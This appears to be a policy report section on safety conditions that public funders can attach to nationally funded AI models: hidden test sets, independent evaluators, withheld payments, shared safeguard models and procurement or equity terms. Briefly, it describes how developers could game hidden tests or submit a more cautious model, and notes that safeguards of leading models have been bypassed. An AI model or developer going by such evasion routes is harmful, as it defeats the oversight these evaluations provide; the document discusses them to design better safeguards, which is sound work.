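The JAI-Trust project, led by Sekine, has built a prototype that keeps test questions hidden to stop teams from training on them. The developer runs the model on its own computer, where a small program requests prompts one at a time from a central server and sends back each answer for the server to mark. Some prompts are dummies that don't count, and the developer receives only the total score, so it can't tell which answers were wrong. The group tried the system on two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Alibaba, with an initial ¥300,000 (about $2,000) of cloud computing.

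This makes it much harder to train to the test, but a determined developer could still record every prompt that reaches its computer, including the dummies, and train on all of them, so testers need new questions for each round. A developer could also connect a more cautious version of its model than the one it plans to release. If the weights are open, testers can easily check for this by taking a digital fingerprint of the file they tested and comparing it with the file the developer publishes.

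Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check whether hidden questions are fair or whether the judge model interprets them correctly. In May 2026, the JAI-Trust group was still debating whether transparency or fairness should come first. Publishing each year's questions after retiring them would be a reasonable compromise. Even a hidden test covers only the attacks its writers thought of, so a contest should combine it with human red teaming.

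### Who judges the ministry's model

A ministry that has promised the country a successful model may not want to fail that model in a safety evaluation. Giving the evaluation to an independent institute helps, but such an institute is often less independent than it sounds. Japan's AI Safety Institute, for example, belongs to an agency overseen by the economy ministry, which also funds GENIAC. Even if the institute's researchers are scrupulous, their superiors may not want to hear about a delay.

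Several arrangements would reduce this conflict. Parliament could fix the institute's budget for several years, so that an awkward result would not threaten its funding. The institute could publish its findings before the ministry decides who keeps its support. A foreign institute could repeat part of the test, and joint exercises led by Singapore have shown that this is practical. A mixed panel could decide disputed failures, similar to the judging panel for Japan's safety prize, which NEDO's list shows included academics, a lawyer and a researcher from the AI Safety Institute.

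No institute can certify that a model is safe. The British institute has found a way past the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, so none of them would pass a rule that required a model to have no jailbreaks. Testers can judge how much effort an attack takes and what an attacker gains from it, but the funder has to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

### Payment after release

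A funder could hold back 10% of a grant for a year after the model's release, then pay it if the team had run a channel for reporting problems, answered serious reports within a set time and published fixes. Construction clients commonly do something similar, keeping back a few percent of the price until the builder has fixed the defects that appear in the first year.

NEDO already follows its grantees for longer than this. As a condition of the grant, a company must report every year for five years on how it is commercialising its results. If NEDO finds false information in an application, it can cancel the grant and reclaim the money with a surcharge. The administrative processes therefore exist, and adding a page on safety incidents to the yearly report would take very little extra work.

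The less likely a funder is to catch a fault, the more money a team must stand to lose for ignoring it. At 10% of one of SPRIND's €3 million grants, a team could lose €300,000. If the funder checked only one team in four, a team that ignored a serious fault would lose €75,000 on average, so a €100,000 fix would not be worth paying for. If the funder checked every team, ignoring the fault would lose the team the full €300,000, which is more than the fix would cost.

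Funding conditions should reward teams for dealing with faults, because a team that loses money whenever someone finds one has a reason to hide reports or make them hard to file. Small companies may struggle if the funder withholds a tenth of their income for a year, though it could release part of the money each quarter. If a team receives only processor time, the funder can instead withhold computing time for the next version of the model.

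### Shared data, safeguard models and test platforms

Many teams need the same safety materials, so a funder can pay for them once. If 20 teams would each spend $200,000 on writing refusals and tests in the national languages, they would spend $4 million in total. A shared collection that cost three times as much as one team's work would cost $600,000, saving $3.4 million. It would also help teams that would otherwise have done nothing.

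Some publicly funded tools and data already exist, including the testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI). CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists three more from one EU-funded project: multilingual data for teaching models to follow instructions, a dataset for measuring bias against minorities, and an open benchmarking platform. The companies on Japan AISI's task force asked for more public test data in Japanese. They also wanted a way to share information about incidents and attacks, although the task force warned that attackers could use that information too.

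A prize can fund new tools of this kind. NEDO's *GENIAC-PRIZE* offered ¥70 million, ¥50 million and ¥30 million for the best three entries on finding and reducing safety risks. The total of ¥150 million (about $1 million) is 1.5% of what the 2026 GENIAC call offers for models. According to NEDO, judges considered each risk together with its proposed remedy, and whether the entrant had measured it soundly. It's unclear whether safety will remain a regular theme, since NEDO's *GENIAC-PRIZE* (2026) promotes contests on labour shortages and on AI for robots.

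Funders could also share safeguard models, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. A city government could install one in front of several national models and update it whenever someone finds a new attack. If a model's weights are open, however, anyone who wants harmful answers can run it without the safeguard.

Shared tools have two weaknesses. If every team relies on the same refusals and screen, one successful attack may work on all their models. Teams also don't have to use the tools, but a funder can fix this by adding one sentence to the grant agreement that requires each team to run the shared tests and publish the results.

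### The state as customer and shareholder

Governments have more leverage when they buy a service than when they support research, because they can refuse the service. The clearest example among national models is the Indian navy's call, which lists red teaming and monitoring as deliverables.

How much funding terms achieve depends on small differences in wording. A Japanese call for trials of generative AI in schools, reproduced by WEEL (2025), requires suppliers to conform to the education ministry's guidelines on AI use, data and information security, but they need only use the guide to evaluating AI safety as a reference. A supplier could meet that term by reading the guide, without testing anything.

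Better contract terms would name the tests, the languages and the results the buyer will accept. Japan AISI recommends linking evaluation to the terms that divide responsibility for tasks such as retesting after each update, responding to incidents and providing logs. Suppliers will charge for this, and a ministry without technical staff may accept a neat report without understanding it. The terms also cover only the version the state buys, and the public may be using a different one.

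A government that buys equity can also negotiate special rights before it pays, even if its stake is as small as the one India may take in Sarvam. The British government, for example, holds a single special share in Rolls-Royce that lets it block a sale of the nuclear business. A state investor in an AI company could ask for access to safety results, notice before each release and the right to delay any release that fails an agreed test.

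Private co-investors may object to letting the state delay a launch, so the state has to raise the matter while they still need its money. South Korea is at that stage now with its frontier project. Holding equity also gives the state a conflict of interest, because shareholders profit from a successful launch. The right to delay should therefore depend on an outside test, and the officials who manage the investment should not be able to waive it.

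### Matching conditions to projects

Applying every condition to every project would waste money and drive out small teams. The right conditions for a project depend on who will use the model and how much risk it adds.

| Condition | Small research model | Public-service chatbot | Model aimed at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved money | Fixed sum, added to the grant | Part of the contract price | At least 1% of the budget |
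| Gate | Shared tests, with published results | Safe advice and few needless refusals in each language served | Misuse, agent behaviour and dangerous capabilities |
| Tester | The team, with spot checks | The buyer or an outside firm | An independent institute with its own specialists |
| After release | A contact for reports | Monitoring, logs and payment held back | Payment and further computing held back |

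A university with a 7-billion-parameter model for regional languages mainly needs people and data. Shared tests and a few months of paid work by native speakers would probably help more than a formal gate. Testers should prioritize fraud in the local language over weapons, unless the model is unusually good at chemistry or biology.

Everyday mistakes matter most for a chatbot that answers the public on a ministry's behalf. The buyer should test it with the questions people actually ask about benefits, medicines or schoolwork, in every language the service offers. Since the ministry controls access, it can open the service to a few thousand people first, read the logs and withdraw the chatbot if it does badly.

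A model close to the frontier justifies nearly all of these conditions. The developer could offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, so that outsiders have time to find faults while the developer can still fix them for everyone. The delay would frustrate researchers and companies that want to build on the model, and a government that had promised openness would have to explain it.

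The funder should settle in advance what happens if a model it funds fails its safety tests. EUROPA's funders require open weights, so a failure would give them good reason to withhold a model they had promised to publish. The grant agreement could let the consortium keep the full model on its own servers and publish a smaller or less capable version. Without such a clause, everyone involved would be under pressure to find that the model had passed.
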